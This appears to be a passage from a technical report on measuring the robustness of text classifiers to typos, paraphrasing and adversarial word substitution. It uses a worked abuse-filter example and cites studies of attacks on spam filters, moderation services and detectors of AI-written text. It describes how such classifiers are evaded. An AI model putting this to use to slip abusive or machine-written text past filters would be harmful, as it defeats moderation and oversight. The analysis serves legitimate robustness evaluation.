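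The equality also means that a robustness test can be described as running a new, random classifier on clean texts. This classifier randomly alters each text and then labels it with the original, fixed classifier, so its error rates equal those of the fixed classifier on altered texts.

Scher and Trügler measure something slightly different from r_y(x), namely the probability that the prediction changes, whether or not it was right to begin with. This suits cases where nobody knows the correct answer. Their example is an insurer that wants to show a rejected customer that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. With two labels, the two measures are easy to relate. If the classifier labels the clean text correctly, the failure probability equals the probability of a change. If it labels the clean text wrongly, the failure probability is one minus the probability of a change,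 because any change corrects the error. It follows that:

R̃_y − R_y = share of class y that becomes wrong − share that becomes right

Many predictions can therefore change even when the error rates differ only slightly. Pydi and Jog observe that the risk depends only on the distribution of altered texts and labels, not on which original led to which altered text. In an extreme case, a mechanism replaces each spam message with another drawn at random from the same class. Nearly every message changes, but the distribution of spam messages does not (P̃_1 = P_1), so the false negative rate stays the same.

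In practice, only some senders alter their texts. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, treat each class under attack as a mixture of manipulated and untouched examples. If a_y is the manipulated share of class y, and the manipulated texts are otherwise typical of the class, then the error rate is also a mixture:

R̃_y = (1 − a_y) · R_y + a_y · (error rate on the manipulated texts)

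A test that alters every text has a_y = 1, where a_y is the share of texts in class y that are altered. To predict the error rate in use, an operator also needs to estimate how often people make such alterations to texts in each class.

### A worked example: a word filter and typing errors

Suppose a filter flags any text that contains a word from a list of five-letter insults. Exactly one listed word appears in 90% of abusive texts and 2% of benign ones, such as a message that quotes an insult to complain about it. The other texts contain none. The filter therefore misses 10% of abusive texts and flags 2% of benign ones.

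Now a class-blind mechanism alters each character independently with probability 0.05. The filter recognises a listed word only if all five letters stay intact, which happens with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. Assume also that alterations never create a listed word by accident. There are then four kinds of text, each with its own failure probability:

| Kind of text | Share of its class | Failure probability before | Failure probability after |
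|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive, with a listed word | 90% | 0 | 0.226 |
| Abusive, without one | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Benign, with a listed word | 2% | 1 | 0.774 |
| Benign, without one | 98% | 0 | 0 |

Averaging within each class gives the perturbed risks:

R̃_1 = 0.90 × 0.226 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 30.4%

R̃_0 = 0.02 × 0.774 + 0.98 × 0 ≈ 1.5%

The same typing errors triple the share of abusive texts that the filter misses and reduce its false alarms by about a quarter. If 5% of all texts are abusive, the overall error rate rises only from 2.4% to about 3.0%. Out of 10,000 texts, the filter misses 152 abusive ones instead of 50 and wrongly flags 147 benign ones instead of 190.

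The perturbation would lower the overall error rate if fewer than about 2.2% of texts were abusive. At that share, the number of additional misses (0.90 × 0.226 of the abusive class) equals the number of avoided false alarms (0.02 × 0.226 of the benign class). At the 0.29% that Tonneau and colleagues found for hateful tweets, the overall error rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, while the filter would miss three times as many abusive texts as before.

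The miss rate in this example also depends heavily on how many listed words each abusive text contains and how many of those texts come from careless typists. If an abusive text contained two listed words, the filter would miss it only if both broke, which has a probability of 0.226², or about 5%. If only one abusive text in five came from a careless typist, the miss rate would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30.4%, or about 14%.

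### How the altered texts differ from the clean ones

Many perturbed texts have zero probability under P_y. The training data may contain no such texts, and a classifier's accuracy on clean texts does not directly show how it will label them. Two classifiers with the same error rate on clean texts can therefore have very different error rates on perturbed texts.

Alterations can also change the length of a text. If a text has n characters and the mechanism deletes each with probability p, the expected length is n(1 − p) characters. But the number of tokens may rise, because a language model that represents "network" as one token may split "netwrk" into several. Some classifiers process only a fixed number of tokens, so misspellings can leave the end of a text unprocessed.

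A perturbation is fully reversible if no two originals can produce the same output, so that software could restore every original. For example, replacing each Latin a with a Cyrillic а is reversible if the originals contain no Cyrillic letters. A perturbation is lossy, meaning that it destroys information, if different originals can produce the same output. Random deletion is lossy because "fre" may come from "free" or from an original that already read "fre", and nobody can tell which from the string alone.

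A reversible alteration can harm a given classifier as much as a lossy one. If a mechanism writes every word backwards, the word filter will miss almost all abuse, although every text is fully recoverable. The filter fails because it does not undo the change, and its developers can fix that. If the mechanism makes abusive and benign texts identical, no change to the classifier can separate them. Merging texts of the same class does not cause this problem, since the classifier only has to identify the class, not the original text.

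It may be possible to recover averages over the clean class even when nobody can restore the individual texts. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) calls kernels that allow this "reconstructible". Suppose a tester receives 1,000 altered abusive texts, records only whether each contains a listed word, and finds that about 696 do. Since a word survives with probability 0.774, the tester can divide 696 by 0.774 and conclude that about 900 of the originals contained one.

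In matrix form, this correction counts each text that still has its word as 1.29 texts with a word and −0.29 texts without one. A probability cannot be negative, so no program could apply the correction to individual texts. It works for the class as a whole, but it cannot be used to identify which of the 304 texts lost a word.

### Why class-blind noise cannot make the classes easier to separate

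The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of texts. It also equals half of the summed differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance TV(P, Q) is 0 if the distributions P and Q are identical and 1 if no text can occur under both. Schnell (2026) shows in *Who Wrote This?* that 1 − TV(P, Q) is the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum over all texts of the smaller of the two probabilities.

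If a kernel K is class-blind, it cannot increase this distance. Both classes pass through the same K, so the difference between the perturbed distributions is:

P̃_1(x') − P̃_0(x') = Σ_x [P_1(x) − P_0(x)] · K(x'|x)

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Hence:

Σ_x' |P̃_1(x') − P̃_0(x')| ≤ Σ_x |P_1(x) − P_0(x)| · Σ_x' K(x'|x)

The last factor is 1, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to one. Halving both sides gives the data-processing inequality:

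TV(P̃_0, P̃_1) ≤ TV(P_0, P_1)

Luccioli (2025) writes in *Information theory in Lean* that processing data from two distributions cannot make them "easier to distinguish". Intuitively, a classifier could always run the mechanism on a clean text before classifying it, so clean texts are at least as easy to classify as altered ones. If the mechanism is fully reversible, the distance stays the same, because the program that restores the originals is also a class-blind kernel and cannot increase the distance either.

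The distance sets a floor under the two error rates. Let A be the set of texts that a classifier flags. Its perturbed false positive rate is P̃_0(A), and its perturbed false negative rate is 1 − P̃_1(A). Therefore:

R̃_0 + R̃_1 = 1 − [P̃_1(A) − P̃_0(A)] ≥ 1 − TV(P̃_0, P̃_1)

This result is called Le Cam's lemma, and *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) applies it to detectors of AI-written text. A classifier reaches the floor if it flags exactly the texts that are more probable under P̃_1 than under P̃_0. When the two classes are equally common, the lowest possible overall error is half of the floor. Pydi and Jog's optimal-transport formula gives the same value for an adversary with no budget.

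The lower bound applies to the sum of the two error rates, so a classifier can still lower one by letting the other rise. If the distance is 0.68, the two rates add up to at least 32%. An operator who flags no more than 1% of benign texts will then miss at least 31% of abusive ones.

In the worked example, the distance between the classes, measured only by whether a text contains an intact listed word, is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 on clean texts and 0.696 − 0.015 ≈ 0.68 on altered ones. After the alteration, the filter's two error rates add up to about 32%, or 1 minus the distance, which is the lowest sum possible for any rule that uses this feature alone.

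A classifier that reads the whole text may do better, since it could recognise a misspelled insult or use the rest of the sentence. Reducing a text to a single feature is itself a class-blind kernel, so the distance between the classes on that feature can't exceed the distance between them on the full texts. Schnell writes that a cruder score "may lose separation but cannot create it". So 0.68 is a lower limit on the distance between the altered classes, and the true floor for all classifiers may be well below 32%.

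Nobody knows the full distributions of abusive and benign texts, so testers cannot calculate the true distance directly, but they can use the inequality to find a lower bound. If a classifier has error rates R̃_0 and R̃_1, the distance must be at least 1 − R̃_0 − R̃_1.

Some kernels shrink the distance by a guaranteed factor. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) surveys such results, including one based on Dobrushin's contraction coefficient. This coefficient is the largest total variation distance between the outputs of any two inputs:

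η(K) = max over x_1, x_2 of TV(K(·|x_1), K(·|x_2))

The perturbed distance is then at most η(K) times the clean distance. The listed-word feature has only two possible values. A text with the word keeps it with probability 0.774, and a text without the word never gains it, so η = 0.774. Multiplying 0.88 by 0.774 gives the 0.68 found above. The coefficient is less useful for whole texts, because scattered typing errors will almost never turn two long and very different texts into the same string. η is therefore close to 1, and the bound is barely tighter than the basic inequality.

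### Kernels that depend on the class

The proof above relies on both classes passing through the same kernel. If they pass through different ones, the difference becomes:

P̃_1(x') − P̃_0(x') = Σ_x [P_1(x) · K_1(x'|x) − P_0(x) · K_0(x'|x)]

When the perturbation depends on the class, K can no longer be factored out, and the distance between the classes may rise or fall. For example, adding an invisible character to every abusive text and to no benign one can raise it. If the clean texts contained no such characters, the distance becomes 1, however much the classes overlapped before, because the character now identifies the abusive texts.

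If developers train a new classifier on altered texts and disguise words only in the abusive examples, it may learn to flag disguised spelling itself. Whether that helps in deployment depends on who disguises words. If only abusive senders do, the disguise is real evidence of abuse.

The worked example shows a milder version. If typing errors affect only the benign texts, the distance for the listed-word feature rises from 0.88 to 0.885, because some false alarms disappear while the misses stay at 10%. If they affect only the abusive texts, the distance falls to 0.676. For the same reason, tests that perturb one class can give different error rates from tests that perturb both.

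Biggio and colleagues used a class-dependent kernel to test spam filters. They altered every spam email in the test set and none of the legitimate ones. Each filter gave every word a positive or negative weight and added up the weights of the words in an email. The simulated spammer knew these weights and changed the most heavily weighted words first, obscuring typical spam words and inserting words typical of legitimate mail. After 30 to 50 such changes, depending on the filter, all the spam passed as legitimate. The false positive rate at a fixed threshold could not change, because the distribution of legitimate emails stayed the same (P̃_0 = P_0).

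Such a result concerns the filters under attack and does not show that the two classes had become indistinguishable. An email with dozens of inserted words may look unusual, and a filter trained on such emails might learn to catch them. To defeat every possible classifier, the attacker has to make the distributions of the two classes similar. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) describes an adversary who uses an advanced language model to make AI-written text resemble human writing. This reduces the total variation distance between the two classes, which lowers the best AUROC that any detector could achieve.

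In the extreme case, K_1 discards each positive text and returns a random negative one. Then P̃_1 = P_0, and if the negative class is unaltered, the distance between the two distributions is 0. The two error rates of any classifier must then add up to at least 100%. In abuse detection, this would not help an attacker, because K_1 would have replaced every insult with a harmless message.

### Why a particular classifier may still improve

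The data-processing inequality limits the best possible classifier. A real classifier usually falls short of that limit, and a class-blind alteration can bring it closer. Suppose the word filter matches only lower-case letters, and that 4% of abusive texts and 0.1% of benign ones contain a listed word only in capitals. Converting every text to lower case reduces the miss rate from 10% to 6% and raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.1%. The sum of the two error rates falls from 12% to 8.1%, even though the conversion discards information.

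For the listed-word feature, the distance between the classes rises from 0.88 to about 0.92. This is consistent with the inequality, which compares the full distributions before and after the perturbation. The clean texts already contained the capitalised insults, and a better filter could have found them there. Typing errors had the opposite effect on the feature because they could only remove listed words.

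Random noise can also lower the sum of the two error rates if it corrupts a misleading feature. Suppose a badly chosen list contains a five-letter word that appears in 10% of benign texts and only 2% of abusive ones. The filter wrongly flags 10% of benign texts and misses 98% of abusive ones, which is worse than guessing. The same typing errors as before change these rates to 7.7% and 98.5%, so their sum falls from 108% to about 106%.

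Schnell recounts a case from 2023 in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. The detectors relied directly or indirectly on how predictable the wording was, and the new vocabulary made it less predictable. The experimenters altered only human essays, so the fall is a change in R̃_0 and can't be used to estimate R̃_1. It is an improvement only if an essay that ChatGPT has partly reworded still belongs to the human class.

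## When an altered text no longer deserves its label

The formula for P̃_y gives every altered text the class of its original. This is right if a typing error turns "He likes cats" into "He likse cats". But if the classifier separates positive sentences from negative ones, and a program replaces "likes" with "hates", the altered sentence belongs to the other class. When a mechanism often changes the class of a text, P̃_y is a mixture of classes, and the error rate on it is no longer the error rate for class y.

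Whether an alteration preserves the label depends on the task. Changing "He likes cats" to "He likes dogs" alters the meaning but leaves the sentiment just as positive. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that separates Modern English from Early Modern English. For that classifier, replacing "why" with "wherefore" may keep the meaning of a passage but change its correct label.

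For a detector of AI-written text, the label depends on whether a human or a machine wrote the text. Typing errors therefore cannot change it, however badly they damage the text, and a machine-written text keeps its label after a second model paraphrases it. A human essay that a model has reworded is harder to label. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing such detectors, avoids this problem by altering only the machine-written texts.

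### Three definitions of an error

Let c(x) be the true class of a text x, and let X' be the altered version of a random text X. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions of risk in the literature by what they compare the classifier's answer with:

- Corrupted-instance risk compares it with the true class of the original: P(f(X') ≠ c(X)).
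- Prediction-change risk compares it with the classifier's own answer on the original: P(f(X') ≠ f(X)).
- Error-region risk compares it with the true class of the altered text: P(f(X') ≠ c(X')).

They define all three for an adversary who picks the worst alteration within a budget. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) also defines them for a given perturbation, as this report does. The perturbed risk R̃_y of the previous section is the corrupted-instance risk of class y, and Scher and Trügler's measure is a prediction-change risk.

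The definitions disagree about "He likes cats" and "He hates cats". A classifier can label the pair in four ways:

| Label for "He likes cats" | Label for "He hates cats" | Corrupted-instance error? | Prediction change? | Error-region error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Yes | Yes | No |
| Positive | Positive | No | No | Yes |
| Negative | Negative | Yes | No | No |
| Negative | Positive | No | Yes | Yes |

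The classifier in the first row labels both texts correctly, yet its second answer is a failure under two of the three definitions. The classifier in the second row ignores the verb, but it does not fail under those same two definitions. More generally, a perfect classifier has an error-region risk of zero, but its other two risks can be high.

If no alteration changes the true class, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks are equal. If the classifier is also right on every original, all three risks are equal. Diochnos and colleagues also mention a stricter definition, which requires the classifier's answer to differ from both c(x) and c(x'). With two classes this is possible only if c(x) = c(x'), so this definition counts errors only on alterations that preserve the label.

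Diochnos and colleagues prove, for inputs made of random yes-or-no features, that a stable prediction can be a bad sign. For example, suppose an input is truly positive if it has two particular features, but the classifier requires those two and 18 others. A random input lacks ten of the 20 on average, so changing the prediction takes about ten edits. Yet because the classifier predicts "negative" for almost every input, at most three edits are enough to produce an input it gets wrong.

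Error-region risk requires a true label for every altered text. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls it "typically not measurable" for this reason and uses corrupted-instance risk instead, as does Liu. Diochnos and colleagues would keep error-region risk as the definition and treat the other two risks as approximations to it. The accuracy of these approximations depends on how often alterations change the true label, which researchers have studied by asking human readers.

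### How readers judge attacked texts

For *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve attack methods against three classifiers on six datasets and collected 1.5 million altered texts that changed a correct prediction. Crowd workers then rated 5,581 of these texts, with five workers per text, for sentiment or toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5. For most texts, the researchers counted the label as preserved if the median rating was on the same side of the midpoint as the original label.

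By this test, 67.6% of the texts kept their labels. The share was about 81% in each of the three datasets of abusive comments, but 48% to 52% in the three sentiment datasets. One attack turned "the acting is amateurish" into "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier's new answer, "positive", was correct. Some of the texts counted as changed may have been ambiguous, since a median at the midpoint usually counted as a change.

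Readers also disagree with the recorded labels of unaltered texts, so a study needs a baseline. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people a mixture of original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-replacing attacks. Participants gave the recorded label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. They therefore disagreed with the label of 28.14% of the altered texts, but they also disagreed with 11.22% of the originals. If readers err equally often on both, the share λ of altered texts whose label really changed satisfies:

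0.2814 = λ · (1 − 0.1122) + (1 − λ) · 0.1122

This gives a λ of about 22%. Readers gave the original label to 55.4% of the texts altered by BAE, which takes its replacements from a language model, but to 85.9% of those altered by TextFooler, which picks words with similar vectors. The TextFooler figure did not differ significantly from the baseline.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also measured naturalness, or whether a text seems to come from a person. Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered and identified about half of the changed words. An unnatural text can still deserve its label, but a fraudulent email in strange English may not deceive anyone.

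In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a much harsher verdict when they asked crowd workers whether individual word replacements preserved meaning. The workers rated 100 replacements from each of four attacks on BERT, shown with some surrounding text, on a scale from 1 to 7. The share scoring above 5 ("somewhat agree") was 24% for TextFooler and 3% for BAE.

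Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement is. If a share v of replacements is valid and p(i) is the probability that an attack replaces i words, then:

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ_i p(i) · vⁱ

With v = 0.24, an attack that replaces one word preserves the meaning 24% of the time, and one that replaces three words does so only 1.4% of the time. Averaging over the observed numbers of replacements, Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks change the meaning. The formula wrongly assumes that replacements are independent, but they argue that this leads it to overestimate how many attacks preserve the meaning.

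This result is compatible with the finding that about 86% of TextFooler's texts keep their sentiment label, because a review can lose part of its meaning and remain favourable. The 96% figure is therefore not an estimate of λ for a sentiment classifier, though it would be closer to one for a task such as fact-checking, where nearly every word matters.

Paraphrasing can change labels too. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested four commercial moderation services on comments that GPT-3.5 had paraphrased, then checked a selection of the paraphrases of harmful comments by hand. Of those from a public toxicity dataset, 19 of 200 had become harmless, as had 16 of 100 from Reddit. Most paraphrases did retain the harm, as Achara and Chhabra conclude, but wrong labels on 9.5% or 16% of them are enough to distort a miss rate.

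### How label changes distort the miss rate

Suppose a tester alters abusive texts and a share λ of them becomes harmless. Let m be the true miss rate, which is the share of the still-abusive texts that the classifier fails to flag. Let q be the share of the now-harmless texts that it still flags. A tester who keeps the old labels counts every unflagged text as a miss:

measured misses = (1 − λ) · m + λ · (1 − q)

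Solving for m gives the correction:

m = [measured misses − λ · (1 − q)] / (1 − λ)

If a tester measures a miss rate of 30% on 1,000 altered texts, 300 texts are counted as misses. With λ = 9.5%, as in Achara and Chhabra's first sample, 95 of the 1,000 texts are now harmless. With an assumed q of 2%, the classifier correctly passes about 93 of these, but they are counted among the 300 misses. This leaves about 207 real misses among 905 abusive texts, so the true miss rate is about 23%. With λ = 16%, as in the Reddit sample, the true miss rate would be about 17%.

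The corrupted-instance risk in the first example is 30%. The error-region risk is about 21%, because the classifier makes 207 false negatives and about two false positives on the 1,000 texts. To calculate a separate error rate for each class, the tester has to regroup the altered texts by their new class and count the false positives as errors on the negative class.

The measured miss rate exceeds the true miss rate by λ · (1 − q − m). The value of q is uncertain because a text that has only just become harmless may keep much of its old vocabulary, so a classifier may flag it more often than ordinary benign text. If q were 30%, the true miss rate would be about 26%. The benign class needs its own λ, since an alteration that often makes abusive text harmless may rarely make benign text abusive.

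λ must also describe all the altered texts, not only those that fooled the classifier. The workers in *TCAB* saw only successful attacks, so the 19% of abusive texts that lost their label cannot be put into the formula. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, show how large the difference can be. They asked people to replace words in 170 film reviews until a classifier erred, without changing the sentiment, and had other people judge the results. Only 58% of the successful alterations preserved the sentiment, against 90% of the unsuccessful ones.

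The classifier erred on 48.8% of the altered reviews. The share of all altered reviews whose label changed was therefore 0.488 × 0.42 + 0.512 × 0.10, or about 26%, well below the 42% among the reviews it got wrong. The classifier erred on about 38% of the reviews that kept their label (0.488 × 0.58 / 0.744). Label changes tend to be more common among the apparent errors because a reasonably good classifier will usually change its prediction when the sentiment really changes.

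### What each remedy excludes

An attack program can discard altered texts that differ too much from the originals. It often measures similarity with a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set stricter similarity thresholds for TextFooler and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the rejected texts were still valid, since Hauser and colleagues found that readers accepted some replacements below these thresholds.

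Similarity scores can even be higher for texts that preserve the original meaning less well. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe a contest in which six teams attacked misinformation classifiers. For a fact-checking task, annotators compared 100 of each team's successful attacks with the original texts. The table shows their judgements and each team's average score for the same task and classifier on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, which runs from 0 to 1.

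| Main method of the team | Automatic similarity | Share judged to keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 0.89 | 99% |
| Character and word replacement | 0.78 | 96% |
| Spaces inside words, look-alike characters | 0.75 | 62% |
| Word replacement using a language model | 0.68 | 14% |
| Several word-replacing attacks combined | 0.82 | 11% |
| Word replacement and removal | 0.84 | 7% |

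A threshold of 0.8 would reject a typical text from the second team in the table and accept one from the last. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025), the last team's paper, explains that the language model chose words to fit the context, not to match the words they replaced. Even a small change, such as 1990 to 1991, can make a true claim false.

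Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, estimate that testers should discard up to 70% of the texts that attacks generate. They propose an encoder trained on labelled data, which may be better at finding these texts.

Testers can also restrict the list of synonyms. When Hauser and colleagues required each replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word, the success rate of one attack on news topics fell from 79% to 21%. This threshold excludes words that fit a particular sentence but have distant vectors, and it still allows synonyms that are wrong in context. Replacements from a dictionary of synonyms scored 3.83 out of 7 when workers saw the two words alone, but 2.70 when they saw them in a sentence.

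The most direct remedy is to have people relabel the altered texts. Moradi and Samwald advise testers to check word-level alterations and either drop the texts that no longer match their label or correct the label. Dropping them gives the true miss rate m, and correcting the labels gives the error-region risk. The work involved limits the size of the test, and no one could check every candidate that a search tries. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge instead. But GPT-4o gave the recorded label to only 91.5% of the unaltered film reviews in that test, so testers need to measure how often a judge, whether human or model, agrees with the recorded labels on unaltered texts.

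### Why a filter must handle such texts anyway

One objection to all these remedies is that a deployed filter has to label whatever people send, including garbled and badly reworded messages that may no longer mean what the original meant. This is a good reason to keep such texts in the test, but they should be scored against the label they now deserve (error-region risk), not the original's label (corrupted-instance risk). If a paraphrase has removed the abuse, the filter should let the text through, and a test that counts this as a miss gives better scores to filters that flag harmless messages.

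Moradi and Samwald expect a robust system to ignore changes that do not matter and respond to those that do. They add or remove "not" partly to test whether it responds. An attacker also gains little from an altered text that no longer deserves its label. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that hate speech fails in its purpose if readers do not perceive it as hateful.

The original label remains correct if the class depends on something the alteration cannot change. For example, a moderator who wants to ban people for attempted abuse may count a botched insult as abuse. The true class then depends on the sender's intention, so c(x') = c(x) and the two risks are equal. The objection does not support prediction-change risk, which penalises a filter for every change of answer, even when the new answer is correct.

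Measuring error-region risk also requires a rule for labeling nonsense. The annotators in the fact-checking contest found that 30% of Fazla and colleagues' texts made no sense. A moderator might reasonably treat gibberish as harmless, while a mail service might treat it as spam. Testers need to set this rule before they count errors, because it determines whether flagging these texts is correct or a false alarm.

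## Choosing between average and worst-case perturbation

A classifier's error rate on altered texts depends on how the tester picks the alterations, even if every altered text keeps its label. In the earlier example, random typing errors made the listed-word filter miss about 30% of abusive texts. A sender who knows the list can get every abusive text past the same filter by changing at most one letter. The tester therefore chooses which risk to measure when deciding whether to sample perturbations from a particular distribution or search for ones that cause errors.

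### Four risks

The average-case risk of a single text x is its failure probability r_y(x), and the average-case risk of the whole class is the perturbed risk R̃_y.

The worst-case risk requires a perturbation budget instead of a distribution. Let B(x) be the set of texts within the budget, including x itself. A text counts as a failure if the classifier errs on at least one member of B(x), and the worst-case risk of the class is the share of such texts:

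W_y = P(f(x') ≠ y for some x' in B(X) | Y = y)

Yang and colleagues express the same idea as a "safe radius", the largest number of word substitutions at which no permitted text causes an error. If the classifier labels every original text correctly, the worst-case risk at a budget of b words is the share of texts with a safe radius below b.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, ignore rare failures. They set a tolerance ρ and count a text as a failure only if its failure probability exceeds ρ:

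T_y(ρ) = P(r_y(X) > ρ | Y = y)

A tester can also draw N independent alterations of each text and count the text as a failure if the classifier errs on at least one. The N-draw risk of the class is:

D_y(N) = Σ_x P_y(x) · [1 − (1 − r_y(x))^N]

With N = 1, this is the average-case risk. As N grows, it approaches T_y(0), the share of texts that can fail at all. That share equals the worst-case risk if the mechanism can produce every text within the budget and no others. The equality relies on texts being discrete, so that each possible output has a positive probability. For images with continuous noise, a single failing pattern can have probability zero, so even unlimited random draws might never produce it.

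The average-case risk can hide large differences between texts. Suppose two filters both have an average-case miss rate of 10%. The first misses each abusive text 10% of the time, while the second always misses the same tenth of texts and never misses the others. With ten draws per text, the N-draw risk is 65% for the first filter and 10% for the second. At a tolerance of 5%, the risks are 100% and 10%.

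*Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) uses a continuous scale instead. The method raises the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, to the power q, averages it over random perturbations and takes the q-th root. Setting q = 1 gives the average case, and the result approaches the worst case as q grows. Robey and colleagues object that it is unclear what a particular value of q means for robustness, which makes it hard to choose one. A tolerance or a number of attempts is easier to explain.

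### The four risks on the word filter

In the example, 90% of abusive texts contain a listed five-letter word, and each of these has a 0.226 probability of getting past the filter on a single draw. The other 10% always get past it. The probability that an abusive text gets past the filter at least once in ten draws is therefore 0.90 × (1 − 0.774¹⁰) + 0.10, or about 93%.

| Risk | Abusive texts missed | Benign texts flagged |
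|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 10% | 2% |
| Average case | 30% | 1.5% |
| Tolerance of 10% | 100% | 2% |
| Tolerance of 25% | 10% | 2% |
| At least one failure in ten draws | 93% | 2% |
| Worst case, one changed character | 100% | At least 2% |

The miss rate at a given tolerance can be above or below the average-case risk. Here it drops from 100% to 10% as the tolerance passes 22.6%, because all the texts with a listed word have the same failure probability. On real texts the failure probabilities vary, so the miss rate is likely to fall more gradually, but reporting it at several tolerances is still worthwhile.

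In the worst case, the classifier may flag more than 2% of benign texts, because a search for perturbations could turn a harmless word into a listed one. The example's assumption that this never happens applies only to random errors.

### What an operator can learn from each figure

If senders make only accidental errors, at the assumed rate, about 3,000 of every 10,000 abusive messages will get through. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, connects such averages to the probability of failure per demand, which engineers use for systems that respond to separate requests, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system. An operator can compare this probability with an acceptable level of risk, which need not be zero.

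The ten-draw figure applies to a sender who knows nothing about the filter but retypes a rejected message, with fresh random errors, up to nine times. If the message contains a listed word, the sender needs about 4.4 attempts (1/0.226) on average to get it through. If the operator blocks an account after three rejected messages, the share of abusive messages that eventually get through falls from 93% to 58%. These calculations assume independent attempts, but a sender who misspells the same word in the same way each time gains nothing by trying again.

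A tolerance is useful when many versions of the same text circulate. For example, a mail service might want to count the known scams for which more than one in ten variants gets past its filter. An average over all the variants would not give that count.

The worst-case figure applies when the sender knows the filter's weaknesses or can search for them. Zhao therefore associates worst-case robustness with security and the probability of failure with reliability.

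The number of edits needed to cause an error is also a poor guide to how often accidental edits will cause one. Scher and Trügler make this argument about the distance to the nearest input that changes a prediction. Suppose the filter's list also contained 20-character phrases. A text with two such phrases would need two edits to get through, while a text with one five-letter listed word would need only one. But at the same rate of typing errors, the first text would get through 41% of the time and the second only 23%.

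### The choice can change which classifier looks best

Robey and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They added uniform random noise that could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, and also used an attack called PGD to search for harmful noise within the same limit. The table gives error rates for three of the methods. Adversarial training uses examples found by a search like PGD, while Robey and colleagues' own method concentrates on the random perturbations with the highest loss.

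| Training method | Clean images | Average case | Tolerance of 10% | Tolerance of 1% | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.6% | 8.7% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 98.8% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 16.8% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 6.2% | 6.2% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 99.3% |

Their method has the lowest risk of the three on average and at both tolerances, but it fails on almost every image under attack. Adversarial training nearly halves the errors under attack but raises the error rate on clean images by about ten percentage points.

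Robey and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain the gap. For two classes with bell-shaped distributions and inputs with many dimensions, the best linear classifier that is allowed some failures has almost the same risk as the best classifier on clean inputs, because random noise rarely moves an input far in the one direction that would change the answer. If no failures are allowed, the difference between the two risks does not vanish.

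When the number of edits is fixed, random edits are less likely to hit a given word in a longer text. A single random character change has a 5% chance of hitting a given five-letter word in a text of 100 characters, but only a 0.5% chance in a text of 1,000. A sender who chooses the position can hit the word every time. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in film reviews, where attacks usually succeeded but random substitutions seldom caused errors.

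### The lowest robustness over a set of distributions

An average-case risk requires a known perturbation distribution, which testers rarely have. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose choosing a set of admissible distributions and reporting the lowest robustness that any of them gives. Robustness here is one minus risk. In the notation of kernels, if 𝒬 is the admissible set, the non-parametric robustness of a text x from class y is:

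min over K in 𝒬 of Σ_x' K(x'|x) · 1[f(x') = y]

If the set is infinite, it may have no exact minimum, and the greatest lower bound takes its place. Wang and colleagues prove that, averaged over all inputs:

worst-case robustness ≤ non-parametric robustness ≤ average-case robustness

The second inequality holds if the assumed distribution belongs to 𝒬, because a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value for any member. The first inequality holds for each text. If no permitted alteration causes an error, robustness is 1 under every distribution. If some alteration does, the worst-case robustness is 0, the lowest possible value.

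The non-parametric figure equals the worst case if 𝒬 contains every distribution over the permitted alterations, because 𝒬 then includes one that always yields a failing alteration wherever one exists. Any difference between the two therefore comes from the tester's restrictions on 𝒬.

Robustness also depends on whether the distribution of perturbations may vary with the input. Suppose that abusive texts have 100 characters, and that each position falls inside the listed word in 5% of the texts that contain one. If a mechanism changes one character and draws its position from the same distribution for every text, it hits the word in 5% of these texts, whatever the distribution. The filter then misses 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10, or 14.5%, of abusive texts. If the position may depend on the text, the mechanism can always hit the word, and the miss rate is 100%. More generally, choosing the most harmful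 distribution separately for each text does at least as much harm as choosing one for all texts.
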